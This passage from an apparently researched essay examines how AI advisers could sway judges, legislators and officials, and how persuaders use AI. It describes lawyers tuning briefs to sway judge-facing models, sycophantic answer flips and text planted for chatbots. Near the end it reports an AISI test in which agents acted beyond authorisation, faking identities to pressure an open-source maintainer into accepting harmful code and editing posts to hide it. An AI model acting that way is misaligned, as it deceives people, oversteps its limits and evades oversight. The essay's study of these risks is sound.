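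In the one change of mind the trial recorded, judges with access to JudgeGPT became more supportive of using such tools in their work. Their support rose by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, where the control group already averaged above 3. The increase was about as large among judges who received the tool without the targeted course. Good experiences with an adviser may lead judges to rely on it more, but the survey didn't measure how readily they would accept its view of a case.

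The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* argues that newer models would probably produce larger gains, because they write better and invent less than GPT-4. They might also influence judges more, because a judge who hasn't seen an error for months may stop checking.

### Advice to civil servants and executives

In experiments in the Netherlands, researchers gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, so they could tell whether the prediction swayed people. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants gave the algorithm's prediction no more weight than the expert's, which the researchers took as evidence against automation bias.

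In the researchers' second study, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert again made no clear difference. When the researchers repeated the design with civil servants, they still found no automation bias, and the ethnic pattern did not reappear. They suspected that the civil servants had become more careful after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits.

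These results are reassuring about blind deference to machines, but they are weaker evidence about persuasion. If an expert's advice and an algorithm's advice each raise the chance of a dismissal by 10 percentage points, the test shows no automation bias, even though the algorithm has changed one decision in ten. The ethnic pattern in the second study also suggests that slanted advice may work best when it supports what an official is already inclined to believe. Such advice could give an official a respectable reason to act on a prejudice without changing her mind about the teacher.

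For executives, the closest test is an experiment that the Harvard Business Review described in 2025. Managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price, then either consulted ChatGPT or discussed the forecast with one another, and could then revise their answers. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and made worse forecasts than those who had talked to one another.

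AI does seem to have affected the executives' beliefs, but nobody had told ChatGPT to argue for a higher price, and part of the difference may come from colleagues who talked one another out of their optimism. The accuracy result depends on how one share price moved over a short period. If the price had jumped, the same optimism would have looked like good judgment. Like the survey volunteers, the executives also lost nothing if they were wrong.

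### Writing assistants that take a side

An adviser can also influence people while they put their views into words. In an experiment that Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them got suggestions for how to continue from a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one answer. Their posts leaned towards that answer, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

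The participants were ordinary people recruited online, and many probably had no firm opinion on the question. It would be a mistake to expect an effect of the same size on a judge who has read the file and heard both parties.

How it came about is still relevant, because drafting is one of the main things judges used JudgeGPT for. A writing assistant isn't presented as an advocate, and people who accept its sentences may come to regard the ideas as their own. How much this matters probably depends on when a judge uses it. If she has already decided to acquit and wants her grammar corrected, there is little left to persuade her of. But if she asks for a draft while the case still seems close, the first version may determine which arguments she goes on to consider. Clerks and policy analysts often write that first version, so the assistant may influence them instead.

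The Pakistani trial offers some evidence that AI wording ends up in rulings. Opinions by judges with access to JudgeGPT contained more text that detection software classified as AI-generated. The increase was not statistically clear for judges who had taken the targeted course.

### Persuading the assistant instead of the judge

If a judge relies on an AI adviser, a lawyer can try to persuade the AI. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how easy this is. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Competent lawyers had disagreed about every case, so a good argument for either side could plausibly succeed.

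Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. The researchers then told 20 model setups, including versions of three of the advocates, to decide cases as a court would. For each decision, the setup received the facts of the case and two opposing arguments from different advocates. Because every advocate argued both sides of every case, each would have won about half the time if the deciding model had ignored the quality of the arguments.

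None of the 20 did. On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on which model decided. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 91% of the time. The table shows five of the setups.

| Deciding model | Strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest | Decision changed when the two sides swapped order | Decision changed after an argument from one side only |
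|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

Some response to good advocacy is desirable, since a hearing requires a judge who is open to persuasion. These cases also have no agreed right answer, so a changed decision isn't necessarily a mistake. But the order of the arguments has no legal significance, so it shouldn't affect the decision. Even the most consistent model changed its decision in 11% of trials when the order was reversed.

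A low win rate for the better advocate can be misleading. GPT-5-nano looks the hardest to sway in the first column, but it reversed its decision more than half the time when the two sides swapped places. Suttle and Lillis conclude that such small models are hard to persuade in a two-sided contest partly because they can't identify the better argument.

The last column is closest to the situation of a judge who gives her AI assistant one party's brief and asks what it thinks. The larger commercial models mostly kept their original answer, but several others changed theirs. The results also depended on how the question was put. When the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 its own earlier decision and then replied with the opposing argument, it changed its answer 55% of the time instead of 11%. They attribute this to sycophancy, a learned tendency to agree with the user. An aide who argues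 with the assistant until it changes its answer may then tell the judge that the AI agrees, although that agreement is very weak evidence for the aide's position.

Arguments that persuade AI models may not be the ones that impress lawyers. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on 100, barely more than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, and it was also the most successful at persuading the models that made the decisions. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although it was consistently the least persuasive to those models.

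The models also differed in how they responded to the number of arguments. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen favoured the advocate who made more, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. Making many claims worked well on British survey participants, but it could therefore backfire with some AI advisers. A lawyer who knew which model a court used could adjust the number of arguments to suit it.

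A lawyer gets one chance to present an appeal to a particular judge, but if she can buy access to the same model, she can try hundreds of versions of a brief on it before filing one. In Suttle and Lillis's main experiment, which ran 24,000 trials, the advocates wrote the most convincing argument they could without testing drafts this way. A party that tested and revised its brief might therefore do better than these win rates suggest.

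The effect on rulings would depend on how often the judge follows the assistant. Suppose a strong brief raises the chance that the assistant backs a party from 50% to 72%, as the strongest advocate did with GPT-5.1. If the judge adopts the assistant's answer in one in five close cases and otherwise ignores it, the party's chance of winning rises by 0.2 × 22, or 4.4 percentage points. That is less than half the shift a good argument from a trusted source might achieve directly, but the same brief could be reused wherever judges consult the same model. JudgeGPT alone had an average of 428 active users a month.

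The one-in-five figure is an assumption. No judge took part in the experiment, so it did not test whether a persuaded assistant would in turn persuade a judge. Fifteen cases are a small sample of the law, and companies have since replaced several of the models. Within that sample, the finding that even capable models respond to the advocate's skill is fairly secure.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave sitting decision makers AI systems that argued for opposite outcomes and then recorded what they decided. Researchers could run such an experiment with judges at reasonable cost. Each judge would receive the file of an invented but realistic case in which the law is unclear. Some judges, chosen at random, would get an AI adviser that favours the claimant, and others one that favours the defendant. Both advisers would have to stick to true statements, so that the experiment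 measured the effect of selection and argument rather than lies. A third group would instead get the claimant's version as a memo from a human clerk, to show whether slanted advice has more effect when it comes from an AI.

A trial the size of the Pakistani one would be large enough. If 1,559 judges each decided one case and half got each version, the standard error of the difference in rulings would be about 2.5 percentage points. Researchers would almost certainly detect a difference of 10 points but would often miss one of 3 points. They could detect smaller differences by having each judge decide several cases.

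Some judges should also receive a reply from the other side before ruling, as they would in court. A few weeks later, the judges could decide a related case without any AI. If those who had the claimant's adviser still leaned towards claimants, the advice would have changed how they think about that area of law, as the economics course seems to have done for American judges.

Experiments with politicians and executives should include their staff. An aide would consult the AI adviser and write the usual one-page memo, and the decision maker would see only the memo. Comparing the aide's conversation with the memo and the final decision would show whether the adviser's slant reached the decision or the aide filtered it out. Small samples would be a problem, as in the lobbying experiments.

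The weakness of invented cases is that nobody goes to prison or loses a home over them, and judges who know they are in a study of persuasion will be on their guard. Researchers could not ethically slant the advice in real cases, but they could randomise a choice that has to be made anyway. For example, an AI assistant that summarises two opposing briefs must put one of them first. If a court let the software choose the order at random and recorded who won, it would learn whether the order of the briefs, which sways language models, also sways the judges who read their summaries.

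## How far decision makers already rely on AI

A slanted AI adviser can influence a ruling or a vote only if someone in the judge's or legislator's office uses it. Many judges, legislators and civil servants, or their staff, now use AI tools, mostly for research and routine writing. It is much harder to tell how often the tools affect their decisions.

### Judges

The best survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), covers US federal judges. In December 2025 it asked a random sample of 502 judges, drawn from a list of 1,738, by email how often they used twelve named AI tools in their work. Of the 112 (22.3%) who replied, 5.4% used at least one tool daily, 17% weekly, and 39% monthly or rarely, while 38.4% had never used any.

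LawNext, a legal technology site, gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. The 390 judges who didn't reply create more uncertainty. The true share of AI users in the sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of them used AI, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Only six appeals judges replied, so the survey provides almost no information about the courts whose rulings bind the most people.

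Fifteen judges who had reported using an AI tool, three of them every week, later ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Some may not think of a search tool as AI. The most common tool was the AI feature in Westlaw, a legal research service that judges used long before it added AI. Of the judges, 38.4% reported some use of this feature, and ChatGPT came second at 28.6%.

Legal research was the most common use of AI, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Five judges said they used AI to inform decisions, and two said they used it to make decisions, though it isn't clear what those two meant.

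Even routine uses of AI can bear on a judge's decision. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, has used AI during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told Wu in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that he gives an AI tool the court filings and gets back a timeline of the case and a list of each side's claims. He may then ask it for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling, but only after he has decided. A tool that found weaknesses more readily in one side's argument than in the other's could influence the hearing, well before it drafts a ruling.

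Judges who avoid AI may still depend on it through other people. About 40% of the surveyed judges said others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and some did not know whether their staff used it. One judge used no AI tools but was given findings by a spouse who did.

Courts have also begun to adopt tools made for judges. The start-up Learned Hand told Wu that the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states were using its system. Los Angeles County's court began a pilot in March 2026. Training could increase use, as the JudgeGPT course did in Pakistan.

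### Legislators and their staff

Legislators' staff appear to use AI more than federal judges do. A survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that 44% of state legislative staff in the US used AI for work in 2025, up from 20% the year before. Will Clark of the conference told the newsletter State of the Art the real figure was probably higher, since the survey counted only people "willing to admit" it. Notizie.it's *Come l'intelligenza artificiale sta cambiando il lavoro parlamentare* reports that half of 518 parliamentary assistants surveyed in France in early 2026 used AI daily, and about another third used it at least weekly.

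The US House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's assistant Copilot in 2025, and about half are now in use, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). One aide uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. A House subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions for members to ask them. The choice of witnesses considerably influences what members hear.

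In another case, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's summary of an amendment into the public record of a defence bill. The Post learned of it only because he left in the time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna defended him and said that most staff use such tools.

Some members of Congress consult chatbots themselves. Senator Tommy Tuberville spends long drives asking ChatGPT about the government health programmes Medicare and Medicaid, and compared it to talking to an expert. While working on a housing bill that has since passed, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up single-family homes. Representative Mark Alford told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant*, that he used Grok to prepare for a hearing with the secretary of state.

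Heads of government and ministers also consult chatbots. Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, including whether he should think the complete opposite. In March 2025 New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. The question about businesses matters most here, because the explanation a minister accepts for a problem partly determines which policy he or she chooses. The records don't show that Kyle changed any policy because of the answer.

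The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, reported in *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) that 88% of parliaments use AI, according to preliminary data. The figure doesn't show how many members take advice from a chatbot, because a parliament could count as a user if just one department transcribes speeches with AI.

### What AI detectors can show

Politicians may not admit to using AI, so some researchers look for its style in their texts. For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 1,400 written statements published in the UK Parliament between 2014 and 2020, before chatbots were in common use. A language model summarised each statement, and models then wrote new statements from the summaries. The detector learned which words and combinations of words distinguished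 the original statements from the AI-written ones.

Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) reports that an AI detector flagged 243 of about 4,200 statements. The flagged share rose from 3.5% at the start of the study period to 15% in 2026. None of the flagged statements disclosed AI use. Most of the early 3.5% were probably false alarms, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. If the detector still wrongly flags 3.5% of human texts but catches every AI one, a 15% rate would mean that AI helped write about 12% of the statements.

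The British texts were written statements, not motions by MPs as Holyrood describes them. Ministers use these statements to announce policy, and civil servants usually draft them, so the finding concerns government departments more than ordinary MPs.

The Economist ran speeches, questions and comments of more than 100 words from Canada's House of Commons through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged as much as 20% of what members said in late 2025, according to CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026). Some members denied using AI to write their remarks. Others said they used it for research, and one said he would probably keep a sentence if it was really good.

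How much legislators use AI to write depends heavily on the type of text. Decker judged in *Who Uses AI in Congress?* that about 3% of floor speeches in the US Congress were largely AI-written, compared with 26% of "extensions of remarks", which members submit in writing, often to congratulate somebody. A high figure for a whole legislature may therefore come largely from texts that don't decide anything.

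Detectors also miss the uses that matter most for persuasion. If a minister asks a chatbot which of two policies to adopt and then announces the choice in her own words, a detector will find nothing. But it may flag a speech because an aide used AI to tidy the grammar, even though the AI had no influence on what the speech proposed.

### Civil servants and the military

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries, 68% of whom had used generative AI at work. In the UK the share had risen from 22% in 2023 to 55%. More than 70% of users wrote emails with it, and more than half used it to read, review or edit documents.

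These figures probably overstate AI use, because the researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online survey platform whose members tend to be comfortable with technology. Most respondents also had little part in decisions that bind many people, with about a third working in education and a fifth in healthcare. In legislation and governance, the category closest to policymaking, 51% of British respondents and 68% of American ones used some form of AI, but the British figure comes from only about 80 people.

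Among respondents, supervisors were more likely than other staff to have used generative AI (77% compared with 62%), so use does not seem to decline as responsibility increases. Many people had also started using it on their own initiative. In the EU countries, 65% of respondents had used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. An employer that doesn't know which chatbot its analysts use can't check whether that chatbot is slanted.

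Governments have since made AI tools widely available. In a UK trial that the Government Digital Service reported in June 2025, 20,000 civil servants used Copilot for three months and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. In December 2025, the US Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, which offered Google's Gemini to about three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. The three million figure is the number of people with access, and doesn't show whether any commander relies on Gemini for more than paperwork.

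Drafting regulations brings AI closer to binding decisions. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Gemini draft its rules. The Economist (2026) reports that US governors and state agencies are using AI partly to cut back existing regulations. A tool that lists which of 5,000 rules look unnecessary has a good deal of influence, because officials are unlikely to examine the others as carefully.

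### Executives

*Firm Data on AI*, a 2026 working paper by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, reports a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. The survey is more independent than the many polls of executives published by software companies, which have an interest in the answers.

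Executives' average of an hour and a half of AI use a week is little compared with the time they spend in meetings, but it may be enough to influence a major decision. An executive could ask a chatbot whether to buy a competitor and read the answer in ten minutes. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of influence, as is the number of people who see a message. The average also leaves out AI use by the analysts and consultants who prepare the papers executives read.

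### Errors that reached official decisions

Mistakes sometimes reveal AI use that surveys would miss. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, from a match at Aston Villa, after advice from West Midlands Police. The police evidence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that AI was not involved. In January 2026 he corrected himself and said the invented match had come from Copilot.

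The invented match was one of several errors. A review by Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. Copilot's false claim suited the police, but there is no good reason to think that Copilot gave them the idea of a ban, or that the group would have decided differently without the claim. The chief constable's first answer is more worrying, because it showed that he did not know AI had contributed to advice he was defending in Parliament.

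In July 2025 two US judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations, after lawyers in the cases pointed out the errors. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with a draft. Both said the rulings had gone out before the usual review. Wingate's corrected order still blocked the state law in dispute, so the errors apparently had not determined the result.

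AI's role is less certain in the case of Sandie Peggie, a Scottish nurse who had objected to sharing a changing room with a transgender doctor. The employment tribunal's judgment of December 2025 attributed a quotation to an earlier case in which it does not appear, and the tribunal issued a correction. Critics suspected that the quotation came from a chatbot. Chatbots invent quotations, but people also mistake their own notes for quotations, so the error alone doesn't show that anyone used AI.

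In all these cases, outsiders with a reason to look closely noticed the errors. Losing parties read a judgment line by line, and journalists and MPs were already examining the football ban. A confidential briefing to a minister has no such readers, so its errors may never be noticed. Careful staff can catch some of them. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a clerk who wrote a memo herself and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one too. Ten of the eleven cases the tool cited did not exist.

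Invented cases and matches are also the easiest errors to find, because anyone can look them up. If an AI tool accurately describes nine real precedents but leaves out a tenth that favours the other side, a clerk who checks every citation will find nothing wrong. Courts that respond to the recent embarrassments by verifying citations will therefore catch more accidental errors than attempts at persuasion.

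None of these errors is evidence that anyone tried to use AI to persuade an official. A language model invents a case because it produces plausible text, and the invention often supports whatever the user is arguing. If police officers who wanted to admit the fans had asked Copilot for evidence, it might just as easily have invented a peaceful match. A slanted tool would favour the same side whoever asked, so a fair test would ask it the same question for users who want opposite answers. A handful of known errors can't replace that test, because even if a tool's errors were equally likely to help either side, five errors would all help the same side 6% of the time.

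The errors show that chatbot text can pass through a police force or a judge's chambers and into an official document without anyone checking it properly, so deliberately slanted text could too.

### Search, summary, draft and recommendation

Officials who say they use AI may rely on it to very different degrees. The tasks listed in the survey of federal judges fall into four degrees of reliance, though a judge could select several tasks.

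| Degree of reliance | Share of surveyed judges | How a slanted tool could change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 30.0% do legal research | It leaves out a relevant source |
| Summary | 15.5% review documents, 7.3% summarise text or audio | It plays down one side's best argument |
| Draft | 1.8% draft documents filed in cases | It sets the wording and the reasons |
| Recommendation | 4.5% inform decisions, 1.8% make decisions | It proposes the decision itself |

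No experiment has compared all four on the same decision makers. A recommendation probably gives the tool the most influence over a single choice, provided the user is undecided and has no time to work through the question, since she only has to agree. But a recommendation is also the easiest form of advice to resist, because the user can see which side the tool has taken and ask someone else.

A summary doesn't openly take a side, and readers may not notice what it leaves out. The survey suggests that summaries are also much more common than recommendations, so they could have more influence in total. Suppose, for illustration, that a slanted recommendation changes a judge's ruling 10% of the time and a slanted summary 1% of the time, but she uses recommendations in 1% of her cases and summaries in 30%. Over 1,000 cases, the recommendations would change one ruling on average and the summaries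 three.

If a judge asks for a draft only after deciding the case, as Rodriguez did, the draft is unlikely to change who wins, though its reasoning could still affect later cases. When legislators pass a law, however, they adopt the text itself. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, secretly had a chatbot draft a law to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed that a chatbot had written it only after it took effect, according to Unbias the News. If the chatbot had added an unrequested clause, the council might well have passed that too.

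An AI tool usually has the least influence when it is used for search, because the user still has to read the sources and decide for herself. Search has more influence at the start, when an official is working out what the problem is. Flood asked only for facts about private equity, but an answer that named the wrong cities, or exaggerated how many homes the firms were buying, could have changed what he thought the housing bill needed to fix.

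## Reported attempts to influence decision makers with AI

Most known attempts to influence decision makers with AI have used letters from supposed constituents or imitations of someone the target trusted. Nobody has shown that AI changed an official's decision in any of these cases, and the clearest success is a fraud against a company.

### Letters to regulators

The 2025 campaign against gas-appliance rules in Los Angeles is the best documented case of suspected astroturfing. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran it, is also a partner at a lobbying firm that represents the parent company of Southern California Gas, according to the Los Angeles Times. The gas company opposed the rules, but Klink has not said who paid for the letters. CiviClick's chief executive said CiviClick had approached more than half a million people from its database of advocates, which is about 25 people for every letter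 sent. That response rate is plausible for people who have joined campaigns before, so genuine residents may have sent most of the letters.

Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address, but this is weak evidence that the letters were sent without consent, because a platform can send letters for many people who agreed to it. The agency wrote to 172 of the supposed senders and only five replied, so the number who knew nothing about their letters could be anywhere from 3 to 170.

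Klink said in a sponsored magazine article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he was advertising his work and had reason to exaggerate. He also told the Los Angeles Times that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules, which would have given board members plenty of reason to vote no without the letters. Government Technology republished an early version of the newspaper's story under the title *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, although nobody had established that AI wrote the comments or that they swayed the board.

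The evidence of forgery is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a campaign used a platform called Speak4 to send letters against a similar rule. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written the letters sent in their names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). An opinion article, the Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), says there were only dozens of comments in total, so ten denials are a substantial share. The article also says the campaign's sponsor is a project of the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron. The sponsor denied using AI.

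Takemura recounts that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline, and learned that the constituents named on the emails had not sent them. Replying to each sender is practical for a few emails but not for 20,000.

Campaigns don't need AI to invent supporters. In 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission was deciding whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments were fake, according to The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* New York's attorney general later found fake comments on both sides. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments for repeal, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million against repeal.

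### Letters to one attorney general

In August 2026, a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians and asked them to write to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Bonta and eleven counterparts in other states had sued to block Paramount's $111 billion takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. The group, which The Intercept (2026) reports was incorporated that June, offered on its website to draft the letter with AI.

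According to The Contrarian's article, a documentary researcher tried the tool by typing 14 words thanking Bonta for working to block the merger. The resulting draft urged Bonta to drop his opposition and included a memory of struggling to find work that the researcher had never described. The researcher could still have discarded the draft. This was one test by an opponent of the merger, so it doesn't show how the tool treated people who agreed with the campaign.

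The group's co-founder, Tanner Kelly, also founded the company that supplies the tool. He calls the letters "AI-assisted" and says the campaign is independent of Paramount, but he would not say who pays for it. Warner Bros. Discovery denied funding the texts.

This deception differs from forging a name. The senders are real and can read the letter before it goes out, but the tool may have invented their reasons. That may matter little to an attorney general who only wants to know how many people support a settlement. But if he reads the letters to learn how the merger would affect workers, an invented story of hardship is false evidence, even if a real person sent it.

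Bonta settled in September. Paramount promised, among other things, to spend $300 million more a year on film production in the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California deal on Paramount-Warner Bros. merger spurs frustration, questions about political pressure* (2026), California's governor, the mayor of Los Angeles and the leading candidate for governor had all urged him to settle. Paramount's chief executive had also threatened to move the studio out of the state. With so much open pressure on him, it is impossible to tell whether the letters influenced his decision.

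A large number of letters should matter less to a federal agency than to an elected official. Marcum and Paine (2026), who have handled public comments in the US government, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that federal law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and that the few useful comments can get lost among the rest. In principle, then, a thousand copies of one argument carry no more weight than one. But an attorney general or a county commissioner may see a thousand letters as a thousand votes, so astroturfing is probably most effective against people who face elections.

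AI-generated wording is a poor test of whether a letter is fake. A caseworker for a British MP estimates that AI helped write about half of the emails her office receives, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. Many of these emails may come from real constituents who wanted help with their English or their tone. Another MP's office has stopped answering letters from campaigns that let people write with one click.

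### Impostors on the phone

In September 2024, someone emailed the office of Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, claiming to be Dmytro Kuleba, who had recently stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister. On the Zoom call that followed, the caller looked and sounded like Kuleba, according to GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle*. He asked whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin ended the call and reported it to the State Department, where officials told him the caller was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person.

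The caller seems to have wanted to get a statement from Cardin more than to change his mind. *Deepfake Ukrainian diplomat targeted US senator on Zoom call* (Cluley, 2024) reports that the Senate's security office thought the caller was "likely trying to bait the senator into commenting on a political candidate". An answer about the missiles would also have been useful to a foreign government. FOX 5 DC's *Maryland Sen. Cardin targeted in deepfake Zoom call* reports that intelligence sources suspected Russia, China or Iran, but those early suspicions did not establish who was responsible.

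In June 2025, someone used AI to impersonate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal under a name that looked like Rubio's official email address, then contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails, according to the State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts, according to KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

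Neither impostor is known to have argued for a policy, so the two cases are only indirect evidence about persuasion. They still matter because impersonation can make a weak argument effective. A foreign minister who thought Rubio was asking him to delay a vote might agree without hearing any argument, because he believed the American government wanted the delay.

Impostors have also fooled politicians without AI. In 2023 two Russian pranksters phoned Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, pretending to be a senior African politician, and she told them there was a lot of fatigue over the war in Ukraine. AI helps impostors most when the target knows the face or voice of the person they are imitating, as Cardin might have known Kuleba's.

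In early 2024, fraudsters used deepfakes to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. He suspected a scam, but his doubts went away when he joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes. He made 15 transfers before he checked with head office.

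The Arup employee thought he was following an order, so the thieves did not have to persuade him that the payments were wise. He also wasn't one of the firm's senior executives. But his case shows that asking colleagues, a common way to check a suspicious message, can fail, because the thieves had faked the colleagues too. A few months later, a caller imitating the voice of Ferrari's chief executive tried to discuss a secret deal with another executive at the company. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up.

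### State operations and planted text

AI developers can sometimes observe influence operations directly, because the operators type their plans into the developers' chatbots. In a June 2025 report on accounts it had closed, OpenAI described a group, probably based in China, whose members posed as journalists and political analysts. Among other material, the group used ChatGPT to process a letter to a US senator about the nomination of an administration official. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the letter.

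This letter is closer to elite persuasion than most of the operations OpenAI has described, which generally post comments and articles for the public. Reports like OpenAI's are limited because a developer can see what a user wrote, but not whether a senator's aide read it or what the senator then did. Operators who run a freely available model on their own computers leave no record with the developer.

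A persuader can also publish text for chatbots to find. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year and has few human readers, so analysts suspect that the articles are aimed at AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

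Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found a much smaller problem than NewsGuard had, with only about 5% of the answers repeating false claims of this kind. The questions may explain much of the difference, since some of NewsGuard's assumed the false claim was true and others asked the chatbot to help spread it. In Alyukov's study, chatbots mostly cited the network on subjects that better sources barely covered.

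This is only partly reassuring for decision makers. Thousands of reliable articles cover the war in Ukraine, but a civil servant may ask about a small supplier or a proposed change to a technical standard, on which a chatbot might find only five pages. A persuader who wrote three of them could influence the answer considerably. Neither study shows that an official relied on planted text. To show that, someone would have to trace a claim in an official's memo back through the chatbot to the page where it began, and then show that it affected the decision.

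### When an AI system pressed a stranger for approval

In all these cases, a person chose the target. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) that targeted people without being instructed to. In July 2026, the institute ran a difficult cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents using several models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet.

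In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public open-source project. Anyone can read such a project's code and propose changes, but a maintainer, who may be a volunteer or an employee, decides which to accept. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

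Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that AISI counted, and for nine of the ten runs in which they occurred. Those nine runs were 21% of the model's 43. This rate would be a poor estimate of how often the model behaves this way elsewhere, because many of the actions belonged to one continuous effort and some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

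AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI is not yet sure how far the agent treated the people it contacted as part of a fictional exercise.

The maintainer is in some ways like an official whose signature settles a matter. One approval can affect everyone who installs the software, most of whom will never read the code. In voting terms, the maintainer's pivotal probability is close to 100% if nobody else has to agree. Maintainers also deal with requests from strangers, and a change can look more reasonable when several people seem to want it. The agent's false identities were small-scale astroturfing.

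The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking the request. A cautious person can run suspicious code on an isolated computer and watch what it does, as a member of the public did with code from the same effort, but there is no equivalent test for a tax law. The maintainer could also refuse easily and had no deadline, whereas a minister may have to choose within days between two options that both have influential supporters. On the other hand, the minister has advisers and can ask a stranger to prove who they are, while contributors to open-source projects often use pseudonyms.

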